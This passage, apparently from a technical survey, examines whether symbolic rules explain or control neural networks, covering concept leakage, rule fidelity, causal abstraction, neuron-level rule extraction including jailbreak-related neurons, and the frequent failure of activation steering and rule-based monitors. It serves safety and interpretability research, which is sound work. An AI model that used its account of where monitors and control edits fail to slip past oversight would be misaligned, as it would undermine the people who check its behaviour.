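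It is hard to know when these measures are enough. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, such as the equal roles of 1 and 2 in 1 + 2 = 3. The paper constructs a case in which the constraints pass a check for telling concepts apart but still let several concepts trade places in a longer cycle. It also proves that deciding whether a set of constraints rules out every shortcut is coNP-complete, so all known exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding the smallest set of additions that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard. A designer can check all the possibilities for ten digits, but not for thousands of concepts.

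The risk of misnamed concepts depends on who names them and when. RuleNet's categories matched the original ones except for their arbitrary letters, which did no harm because people interpreted them afterwards. CMR and Steerling-8B train their named concepts on labels, so an outright swap is unlikely. The subtler problem is that a concept can represent something else in addition to what its name describes.

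### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that its name does not cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicted whether a photo showed a man. The model improved its predictions by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for the concept "young".

Concept scores between 0 and 1 make leakage easy because they can carry information about more than the concept. Suppose a model scores "red" as 0.91 for apples and 0.95 for tomatoes. Both scores correctly indicate red, but the predictor can also use the second decimal to tell the fruits apart. If a person then corrects the score to exactly 1, that extra information is lost, and the answer may change for reasons unrelated to colour. Leakage does not lower the model's accuracy, and often raises it, so ordinary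 tests do not reveal it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the task, as with the fruit, from leakage between concepts, in which the score for one concept also reveals another. Task leakage exists when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity tells us about another, Ĉ is the predicted concept, C its true value and Y the answer. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed a measure of this general kind, but tested it mainly on artificial data, where they could control how much leaked. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed two such measures for four designs, each from a single training run:

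| Design | Leakage about the task | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concepts as longer vectors (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Concepts as probability distributions (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

CEM and ProbCBM give each concept more room to store information, and more information leaks through. ECBM's near-perfect scores on leakage are misleading because, as *Measuring What Matters* points out, it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so it doesn't rely on extra information stored in them.

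One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as a makeshift way to limit the information that gets through. Rounding removes the second decimal in the fruit example, though a model could still use the 0s and 1s to carry unintended information. Debot and colleagues used such hard concepts in CMR and in the models they compared it with. In CMR, however, the selector still receives the whole input, and its choice of rule can carry the information that rounding removed from the concepts.

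*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing such bypasses can greatly reduce accuracy, because a list of concepts seldom covers everything a task requires. A labelled bypass, such as Steerling-8B's ε, is better than a hidden one because people can measure how much of an answer depends on it.

Madsen and colleagues tried to limit leakage in the named concepts during training. At first, they always replaced the model's concept scores with the labels, so the scores could not carry extra information to the output. They then reduced the share of scores replaced to half during pretraining and to zero by the end of further training, because no labels are available when people use the model. From then on, training to predict the next token could again put extra information into the scores. Guide Labs tracks four measures of interpretability: whether the model detects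 the labelled concepts, whether named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of each prediction comes from concepts, and whether a concept's direction favours fitting words. None of them measures how much more a concept's score reveals about the next token than its label does, so it remains unknown how much Steerling-8B's named concepts leak.

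## Whether an attached rule explains what the network does

Suppose GAVEL stops a model halfway through an email because the elements "create content" and "click or enter" were both active. The log fully explains the stop, but not why the model was writing a phishing email or whether the activity labelled "click or enter" affected its choice of words. ActivationReasoning's traces have the same limit, since they show how the solver reached a conclusion, not how the language model would have reached it.

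To claim that attached rules help people understand a network, supporters need more than an account of why a rule fired. Their argument rests on three premises:

- the network itself uses the states that the rule's propositions test;
- the network combines those states in the way the rule does;
- both matches hold for inputs that nobody has tested.

If all three are true, reading the rule is reading part of the network's computation. Nobody claims that the network combines states the way GAVEL's rules do. The rule "Threaten AND taxation" describes what an operator wants to stop, and Mistral presumably does not join the two with AND before it writes a tax scam. The argument is more likely to hold for rules that researchers derive from the network itself.

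### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a rule matches what the network computes. Researchers usually measure it as the share of inputs on which the two give the same output:

fidelity = (inputs x for which r(x) = f(x)) / (all inputs tested)

where r is the rule and f the network. This differs from accuracy. If a network and a rule each classify 70% of images correctly in a two-class task, they may agree on every image or on as few as 40%. The lower figure arises when they never make a mistake on the same image.

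Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, extracted rules from convolutional networks, which are image classifiers built from small pattern detectors called kernels. Each kernel produces a grid of numbers for an image. NeSyFOLD reduces the grid to a single number, its length as a vector, and counts the kernel as active if that number exceeds

θ = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the kernel's values over the training images. A kernel with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a threshold of 8.8. The result is a table of 0s and 1s, with one row per image and one column per kernel in the last convolutional layer. A rule-learning algorithm turns the table into a logic program with lines such as:

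`target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).`

One NeSyFOLD rule labels an image a bathroom if the "bathtub" kernel is active, the "bed" kernel is not, and the exception `ab1`, which has its own rule, does not apply. To name a kernel, NeSyFOLD takes the images that activate it most and compares the active regions with objects that people have outlined by hand. A kernel that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers is named "cabinets1 door1", so a reader can't tell from the rule which of the two objects was in the image.

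Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2 to 10 kinds of place and on 43 kinds of traffic sign. Fidelity and accuracy generally fell as the number of classes rose. They suggest this is because each kernel is then used for more classes, so reducing its output to 0 or 1 loses more information. With ten kinds of place, the network classified only 70% of images correctly, and the team built the rules from only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. Those rules may describe the network's behavior on easy images more accurately than its behavior on the rest.

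NeSyFOLD had higher fidelity and fewer conditions than the system in *ERIC* (2020), whose rules were about 15% less accurate than the network they came from. In *ERIC*, allowing longer rules raised fidelity but made the program larger. Padalkar and colleagues shortened the rules by retraining the network so that each class relies on a few strongly active kernels. They report that accuracy and fidelity did not fall, but the shorter program describes the retrained network, not the original.

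NeSyFOLD can also run the program in place of every layer after the last convolutional one. The rule then describes exactly how this hybrid system combines its kernels, because it is the final step of the computation. It doesn't explain the kernels themselves, which span many layers. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, tried to extract rules from every layer of several networks, using conditions of the form "at least M of these N statements are true". Generally, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Explaining a whole network this way would require feeding each layer's rules into the next, so their errors would add up.

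Odense also points out that a symbolic system can represent almost any network as accurately as one likes, but that the system may be no easier to read than the network. Rules can therefore reach high fidelity if they are allowed to be long enough.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than comparing outputs, which cannot show whether a rule and a network work in the same way. It treats the rule as a small program with its own internal variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

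Suppose two networks each raise an alarm for exactly those messages that contain a threat (A) and mention money (B). The "direct" network has the hidden state (A, B), and its later layers raise the alarm when A + B exceeds 1.5. The "early" network has the hidden state (A, B, C), where a previous layer has already set C to 1 if both A and B are 1. Its later layers use only C. The rule "A AND B" has 100% fidelity to both networks, and probes can read A and B perfectly from either.

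We can then run each of them on a threat that does not mention money, but replace B with its value for a harmless message about money.

| | Program | Direct network | Early network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | A = 1, B = 0: no alarm | (1, 0): no alarm | (1, 0, 0): no alarm |
| After replacing B | A = 1, B = 1: alarm | (1, 1): alarm | (1, 1, 0): no alarm |

The swap, called an interchange intervention, exposes the early network. It holds A and B at this layer but no longer uses them.

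*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, scores a match by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which program and network give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the program is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. A middling score can be very weak evidence of a match, though. Trying every pair of the four possible inputs and swapping either A or B gives 32 swaps. The program's output changes in only 8 of them, so the early network matches it in the other 24 and scores 75%, even though its later layers use neither variable.

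Real networks rarely use a separate number for each variable. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, which rewrites the hidden state h as a new list of numbers φ(h). They swap some entries of that list and convert it back with the inverse map φ⁻¹. In most work φ is linear, typically a rotation trained to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be nonlinear, then under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some φ makes them match perfectly. The main assumption is that different inputs give different hidden states. The hidden state then determines the whole input, so a flexible enough φ can recover the input and compute A and B from it, even if the network doesn't store them. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map to a hidden state that leads to the required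 output.

Sutter and colleagues also produced such matches in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Using non-linear maps, they reached an interchange accuracy of 100% even on untrained language models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map is therefore some evidence about the network, but they see no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

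The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. That evidence suggests the restriction would exclude few correct explanations of large language models. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would miss non-linear representations. Even when an algorithm matches a network, others may match it too, since Sutter and colleagues cite work in which many different algorithms align with the same network.

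### Tying rules to particular neurons

Two systems from 2026 start with individual neurons instead of a complete program. One searches for neurons that are sufficient for an output and the other for neurons that are necessary, which can be different neurons. For example, if either of two neurons can trigger an alarm, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and the reverse is true if the alarm needs both.

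Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for sufficient conditions. In their rules, a proposition is that neuron v has the value a, and a rule joins several propositions with AND. For a prompt x, the precision of a rule r is

Prec(r, x) = P[ f(x′ | do(r)) = f(x) ]

where x′ is a slightly altered version of the prompt and do(r) means holding the rule's neurons at their stated values. The rule counts as sufficient if the model's next token stays the same for at least 90% of the altered prompts. To find such a rule, WASD ranks neurons with Circuit Tracer, a tool from Anthropic that estimates how much each one contributes to the output. It adds neurons in that order, keeps those that raise precision, stops at 90%, and then removes any that it can do without.

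On the small model Gemma 2 2B, WASD's rules needed an average of 1.5 neurons for judging the sentiment of a sentence and 2.8 for completing factual statements. Their precision was 91.9% and 92.6%, compared with 46.4% and 48.0% for holding Circuit Tracer's top three neurons. The comparison favours WASD because its search continues until precision reaches 90%, whereas the baseline uses the top three neurons whatever their precision. The published results also don't include a figure for the model without any intervention, so we can't tell how often the altered prompts would have changed the output anyway.

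A more basic problem is that WASD holds each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation recorded for it on the prompt and its variations, a state the network never reaches on those prompts by itself. The rule therefore identifies neurons that can force the output rather than the condition that produced it. Yu and colleagues also found neurons from four Chinese prompts and held them fixed while the model completed English prompts. The model wrote Chinese 89.4% of the time. This is good evidence that those neurons can cause Chinese output, but we learn less from it about how the model picks a language by itself, since it would normally have continued in English.

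Each WASD rule also covers only one prompt and its near variations, and finding it takes over a minute on several graphics processors. Someone who wants to know how the model judges sentiment in general gets a separate short rule for every sentence.

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, look for necessary neurons. For them, a neuron is one of the numbers that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and ablating it means replacing it with an average value while the model writes its answer. Their system, MechaRule, works in four stages:

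1. A language model proposes readable properties, such as "first operand divisible by 3", and a rule learner combines them into rules that separate the model's successes from its failures.
2. An attribution method shortlists neurons, about 43,000 in one of the models.
3. The search ablates neurons in groups. If a group has little effect, the search drops all of it, and otherwise it splits the group in half and tests both halves. It keeps single neurons whose ablation seems to change at least 20% of outcomes, either among the inputs that match the rule or among those that do not.
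4. For each remaining neuron, the rule learner finds a rule that predicts which inputs its ablation will affect.

Testing neurons in groups takes far fewer ablations than testing them one at a time. If only one of 1,000 neurons matters, repeatedly halving the group finds it in about 20 ablations. The search used 2.14% as many ablations as testing every shortlisted neuron individually. It found 66.0% of the neurons that passed the threshold, and 97.0% of those that changed at least half of the outcomes.

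The team tried MechaRule on simple arithmetic and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In the table, a rule counts as good if its predictions correlate with the actual outcomes at 0.70 or higher (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

| Task | Model | Unmodified model's success rate | Neurons found | Good rule on new cases | Good rule fitted to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
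| Arithmetic | Qwen2 7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2 1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J 6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen2 7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 120 |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen2 1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 199 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-J 6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 616 |

For every correct arithmetic answer, there was at least one neuron whose ablation made the answer wrong. But only 399 of the 1,749 neurons have a readable rule that holds on new cases. A readable rule may fit all the known examples and still fail on new ones. In GPT-J, rules for 616 jailbreak neurons fitted the data that produced them, but rules for only 28 held on new cases.

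As a control, Sovrano and colleagues scrambled the success labels before learning the starting rules. The number of good rules on new cases dropped from 399 to 124. Those 124 are not false discoveries, because the final rules still had to predict real effects. When the team skipped the starting rules and grouped inputs by their hidden states instead, they got 342 good rules, so readable rules evidently helped only a little in finding the neurons.

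MechaRule's rules predict when the model's answer depends on a certain neuron, but they don't describe what the neuron computes or how others combine with it. Sovrano and colleagues write that a good rule does not prove the mechanism is uniquely symbolic. Their work builds on earlier research by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to some pattern, such as an operand ending in 0, and make an answer more or less likely. If such a model always added correctly, the rule "output the sum" would have perfect fidelity without describing any of these steps.

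### Rules that form inside language models

Language models also follow rules that nobody attached, which are either stated in a prompt or implied by examples. Studying how they do this shows what an attached rule would have to match to explain what the network does.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models prompts with the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. They wanted to know whether a layer holds the truth of the condition or already holds the answer word. Under this rule, the answer is "dog" whenever the condition is true, so they added prompts with the two words swapped. They copied the last token's hidden state from each of these prompts into a run where the condition was true and the answer was "dog".

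| Source of the copied state | Its answer | Result if the layer holds the condition | Result if the layer holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, condition false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, condition true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, condition false | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma 3 4B with English prompts, layers 20 to 22 held the condition. Copying from the swapped rule never changed the answer when that rule's condition was true, and changed it at least 97% of the time when the condition was false. From layer 23 on, the pattern reversed. Across the three models and six languages, 17 of the 18 combinations passed a strict version of this test, and the other narrowly missed. Conditions such as "the letter is a vowel" also gave a clear result in English.

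This strongly supports the premise that networks use the kind of state a rule tests. For these prompts, the middle layers hold something very like a proposition, and later layers use it. A monitor could read it before the model gives its answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar did not copy states between rules with different thresholds. That test would settle whether the layers hold the truth value of the condition or some information about the number.

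Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for a general "router", a part of the hidden state that turns true or false into one of two answers, regardless of which words those answers are. They trained a linear subspace to play this role, and swapping its contents exchanged "dog" and "cat" in 100% of held-out cases in all three models. When the answers were "fox" and "owl", the same subspace worked at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, it also worked on Tamil and Chinese prompts whose answers were still "dog" and "cat", so it was tied to those words. Allowing only linear maps is therefore not enough to rule out misleading matches. Thavarasa and Sukumar note that without testing the second pair of words, they would have wrongly certified the subspace as a general router.

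Examples can imply a rule too. In an ABA pattern the third item repeats the first ("cup hat cup"), and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B prompts containing two examples of one pattern, made of random tokens, and an unfinished third. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly. The researchers identified three kinds of attention head (the separate units of an attention layer) by copying activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles. Heads in early layers convert each token into an abstract role, A or B. Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers look up the token that has this role.

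Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller transformers from scratch on nearly the same task. These also developed early heads that identify roles, but not the other two kinds. Instead, the networks seem to rotate the hidden state. In a simplified two-number version, the state is (a, b), where a stands for the first token and b for the second, and the output is read from the second position. For ABB, no rotation is needed. For ABA, a 90-degree rotation turns (a, b) into (−b, a), which moves a into the second position.

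The evidence for the rotation is weaker than the evidence for the early heads. Li and Webb tested the heads by changing their outputs, but inferred the rotation from how the states change between layers and what classifiers could decode from them. The two studies also differ in model size, training data and number of examples. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules may be needed before the missing heads appear.

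Their other experiments separate behaviour from mechanism more clearly. To test for an abstract role, they replaced the average state for one pattern with that for the other and measured how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer (the flip rate). In one series, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B during training. As the share of such tokens rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly 0, while accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed close to perfect. The networks had learned which tokens go with which role, and networks with a small vocabulary failed when the tokens' roles were reversed.

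Networks trained on a small vocabulary without this bias had a low flip rate when they first mastered the task, but it rose sharply much later in training. Networks without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, and how they carry out the rule is still unknown.

The rule "continue the pattern of the example" fits all these networks on ordinary prompts, so we cannot tell from fidelity alone whether a network uses attention heads, a rotation, or a memorised list of which tokens go where. Further training may also change the mechanism without changing outputs on the test set, so an explanation can become outdated without anyone noticing.

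### Auditing with an imperfect rule

One reply is that an auditor can use a rule without knowing how the network works. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, lists records that symbolic methods can supply for oversight, including which rules applied, which constraints the system violated, and which version was running. The review also warns of surrogate drift, where rules that stand in for a network gradually stop matching it.

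The reply is convincing when the rule determines the action. If a system refuses because a rule fired, the log accurately records that decision, regardless of what else happens in the network. An auditor can check that the system applied the operator's policy, count its false alarms, and trace a mistaken refusal to one threshold. To do this, the auditor needs to know the error rates for the propositions, but the network doesn't have to combine them as the rule does.

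A rule that describes the network without explaining it can still suggest hypotheses to test. If an extracted program identifies bathrooms mainly by the absence of a bed, an expert can test the classifier on pictures of empty rooms. Inputs on which the rule and the network disagree are also good candidates for human review. Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants, so whether such rules help people understand networks better is mostly untested.

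An auditor learns much less when no rule fires, because the network may still have done what a rule describes without meeting the rule's condition. The early network in the alarm example would pass any audit based on ordinary messages, because A AND B always agrees with its output on those messages. But an unusual input that raised C without raising A or B would set off the alarm, and the rule's log would not show why.

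## Whether writing into the network gives reliable control

An operator can do without an explanation of a network if a rule reliably changes what the network does. For example, if a model makes things up, a rule might add a vector to its internal signals to push it towards refusing whenever a question is about something that does not exist. This rule controls the model only if it detects such questions, refusing is the right response to them, the added vector makes the model refuse, and later layers neither undo the change nor spread it to other behaviour.

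Modest failure rates add up quickly along this chain. Suppose the rule detects 95% of such questions, refusing is right for 90% of them, and the vector works on 85%. If the three are independent, all of them go right in

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 72.7%

of cases, before later layers have had any effect. The figure could be as high as 85% if the failures fall on the same questions, and as low as 70% if they never do. For four independent steps to succeed together 95% of the time, each has to succeed 98.7% of the time. And this counts only the questions on which the rule should act, while detectors also fire on harmless text.

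Measuring the network cannot establish that refusing is right. For example, a novelist who asks for the capital of an invented kingdom wants an invented answer. A rule that detects the kingdom perfectly and always produces a refusal still fails that user. Researchers can measure the effect of writing into the network, and most of the recent evidence against reliable control concerns that step.

### Why a readable signal may not be a writable one

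The layers after a write may respond to a direction u that differs from the probe's direction w. If both have length 1, adding α·w to the hidden state moves it along u by only

α(u·w) = α cos φ

where φ is the angle between them. The same addition raises the probe's own score by the full α. A rule that checked its proposition again after the write would therefore find that it had worked, even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

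*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared two behaviours of the small model Gemma 2 2B. In one, the model always wraps JSON data in code-block markers when asked for it. The researchers took the direction that raises the score of an opening brace and subtracted the one that raises the score of the marker. The result distinguished wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every test answer, which none of 100 random directions of the same length did.

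The other behaviour was inventing answers to questions about made-up things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 on, a probe separated 50 of these questions from 50 about real things without error. The difference between the two groups' average states also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. Amplifying an SAE feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged. A detection direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The angle between this direction and one that raises refusal words such as "cannot" was about 83 degrees (cosine 0.12).

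Turning that detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction helped. The model then refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" It wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

Galeone and colleagues tested whether designers could use such an angle to predict if a write will work, and concluded that they could not. For JSON, a direction computed from the model's activations was also nearly at right angles to the one that worked. Many directions can detect the same property, so the angle to any one of them is weak evidence of whether a write will work, and a designer has to try it to find out.

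*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the same gap in models of several architectures and sizes, where steering along the direction of a hallucination probe corrected none of the errors.

### An agent whose decisions edits could not redirect

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same gap in an agent. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved around a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. It wrote out its reasoning before each move. At many points in that reasoning, the researchers forced an immediate answer and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. From these they computed how decided the model was:

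1 − H/log 4

Here H is the entropy of the four probabilities, so the result is 0 when all moves are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. A non-linear classifier predicted this value from the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.771. Much of this signal may reflect progress through the reasoning, since a baseline that used only the length reached 0.644.

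They then tried to switch the model to a particular other move.

| Intervention | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Copying a small part of the state from another decision | 0% |
| Copying the whole state of the 12 tokens | 20.8% |
| Adding a sentence that calls that move correct | 62.5% to 100% |

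The sentence always worked when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and worked least often when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Skipping a block of one layer changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases, but not in a chosen direction, so a count of changed moves alone could not have distinguished control from disruption.

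Okcu and colleagues warn against concluding that the network does not use the information in these states. They tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, in one simple environment, and had no direction already known to steer this model that they could use to check their set-up. Their classifier also measured how decided the model was, whereas the edits were meant to change which move it chose. A state could reveal how decided the model is without providing a way to change its choice. The experiment is good evidence that these edits fail, but weaker evidence that a direction that reveals a choice cannot also be used to change it.

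### When a feature's label does not describe its effect

Designers who use SAE features have a related problem, because a feature's name usually comes from the texts on which it is most active. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature of Qwen3 1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer", after openings such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added different amounts of the feature's direction while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers for each amount. For scale, the average hidden state at the layer where they added it had a length of about 1,577.

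| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the feature produced fewer disclaimers, although its label implied it would produce more. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher. Most of the answers at that strength were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for intact wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

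A feature of Gemma 2 2B with a similar label gives a cleaner example. Subtracting 200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%. The share written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% of answers passed the wording check. The label accurately described when the feature was active, but nothing in it suggested this change of voice.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not find this everywhere. As they increased another Qwen feature, labelled for humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical words rose fairly steadily. They searched the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other clean switch, although much of the text at the relevant strengths was already damaged. It is therefore unknown how often labels mislead in this way. A designer can check a particular feature by trying several strengths, including negative ones, before using it in a rule.

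### What better directions and labels can achieve

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest benchmark comparing reading with writing. It uses 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Methods that needed training got 144 short examples per concept, written with the help of another language model. The steering test gave the model ordinary instructions and measured whether it included the concept in its answers. A language model scored each answer separately from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. For each steering method and concept, the researchers used the steering strength that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

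| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (trains a small add-on to the weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
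| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but nearly the worst at steering. Choosing SAE features for how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The gap is partly due to training, since ReFT-r1's direction was trained for both detection and steering and steered more than five times as well as the probe's. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's decoder also had to be trained on the answers it was meant to produce.

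Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because many of its labels were poor. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users mark their posts with topics such as "baseball". They counted how often each feature was active in posts with and without a tag, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features that barely affected the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then picked a steering strength for each feature by cross-validation.

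On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored around 0.6 on this model. In AxBench, SAE features had scored 0.19 at one layer and 0.14 at another. Skipping the check on a feature's effect made only a modest difference, so much of the improvement seems to come from better labels.

But the concepts also changed to Stack Exchange topics, and prompting scored higher on these too, which suggests that they are easier. LoRA might also have improved on them. The procedure starts from the features and keeps the best matches, whereas someone writing a rule starts from a concept and needs a feature for it. Prompting still scored higher than feature steering, which Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research.

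### A few internal sites as controls

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, treats up to eight places inside a network, such as the outputs of particular attention heads, as a set of controls. At each site s, a program adds

γ · βₛ · uₛ

where uₛ is a vector, βₛ is its strength, and γ is a dose shared by all the sites. One task was to control how Qwen3 4B answered multiple-choice questions. The quantity to set was the margin between the score of the correct option and the average score of the wrong ones.

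In the feedback test, a controller measured the average margin over a batch of questions and adjusted the dose until the margin was close to a target. Each of the two subject areas had 48 targets, and a hit meant that the average margin ended within 0.3 of the target. The table gives the results for the best of three ways of choosing sites.

| Vectors | Humanities | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
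| Made separately for each question | 46 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Averaged over training questions, then fixed | 8 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| No intervention | 6 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

To make a vector for a particular question, the program runs the model on that question and on a second version with the correct option moved, then takes the difference between the two states. This requires a version of each prompt that already produces the wanted behaviour. A rule written in advance normally has only fixed vectors, and here these were barely better than doing nothing. On the science and mathematics questions, adding more of a fixed vector reliably increased the margin in four of eight runs and reliably decreased it, the opposite of the intended effect, in the other four.

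A separate test of fixed doses measured how well interventions carry over to new questions. Keeping the chosen sites but recalculating the strengths and vectors for the new questions produced about 99% of the desired change, while keeping everything fixed produced about 2%. The network evidently has reusable sites for this task, but no vector that works at those sites for every question.

Fixed vectors did better on simpler behaviour. In GPT-2 small, they produced about 94% of the intended change in sentiment on average, but results varied widely between runs. In Qwen3 1.7B, a higher dose always moved the refusal score in the right direction, but the planned dose missed the target by more than 40% of the required change. CAST still got refusals from a fixed vector, probably because it only had to make the model refuse, not set a score precisely.

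The experiments suggest that writing a fixed change into the network works best for behaviour that can go with almost any content, such as format, tone, topic or refusal. It works worst when the right change depends on the question, as it does for choosing an answer or a move. Most of the models tested are small, so it remains to be seen whether this pattern holds in larger ones.

### What later layers do to a change

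Even a well-aimed write passes through more layers before it affects the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported that when they removed one attention layer's output, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads:

self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

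If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found in many later heads of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

Part of it, possibly 30%, comes from a step that nobody would think of as a repair mechanism. Before producing scores, the model divides the final hidden state by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the state, so the division enlarges everything that remains. With S′ as the new divisor, the change in the token's score is

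(S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the old score is 15 and the state is 2% longer before the removal than after it, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The division alone offsets more than half of the lost 0.5.

According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, much of the rest is not a reaction to the removal either. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons from normal (λ = 1) through absent (0) to reversed (−1), and measured what each later unit contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution followed a straight line:

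E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a unit has own = 0.1 and γ = −0.4. In the unmodified model it contributes −0.3, which counts against the correct verdict. Removing the signal changes its contribution to 0.1 only because the unit no longer has a signal to oppose, though the change can look like a repair. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights involve words for truth or falsity, so the proportion may differ among other units.

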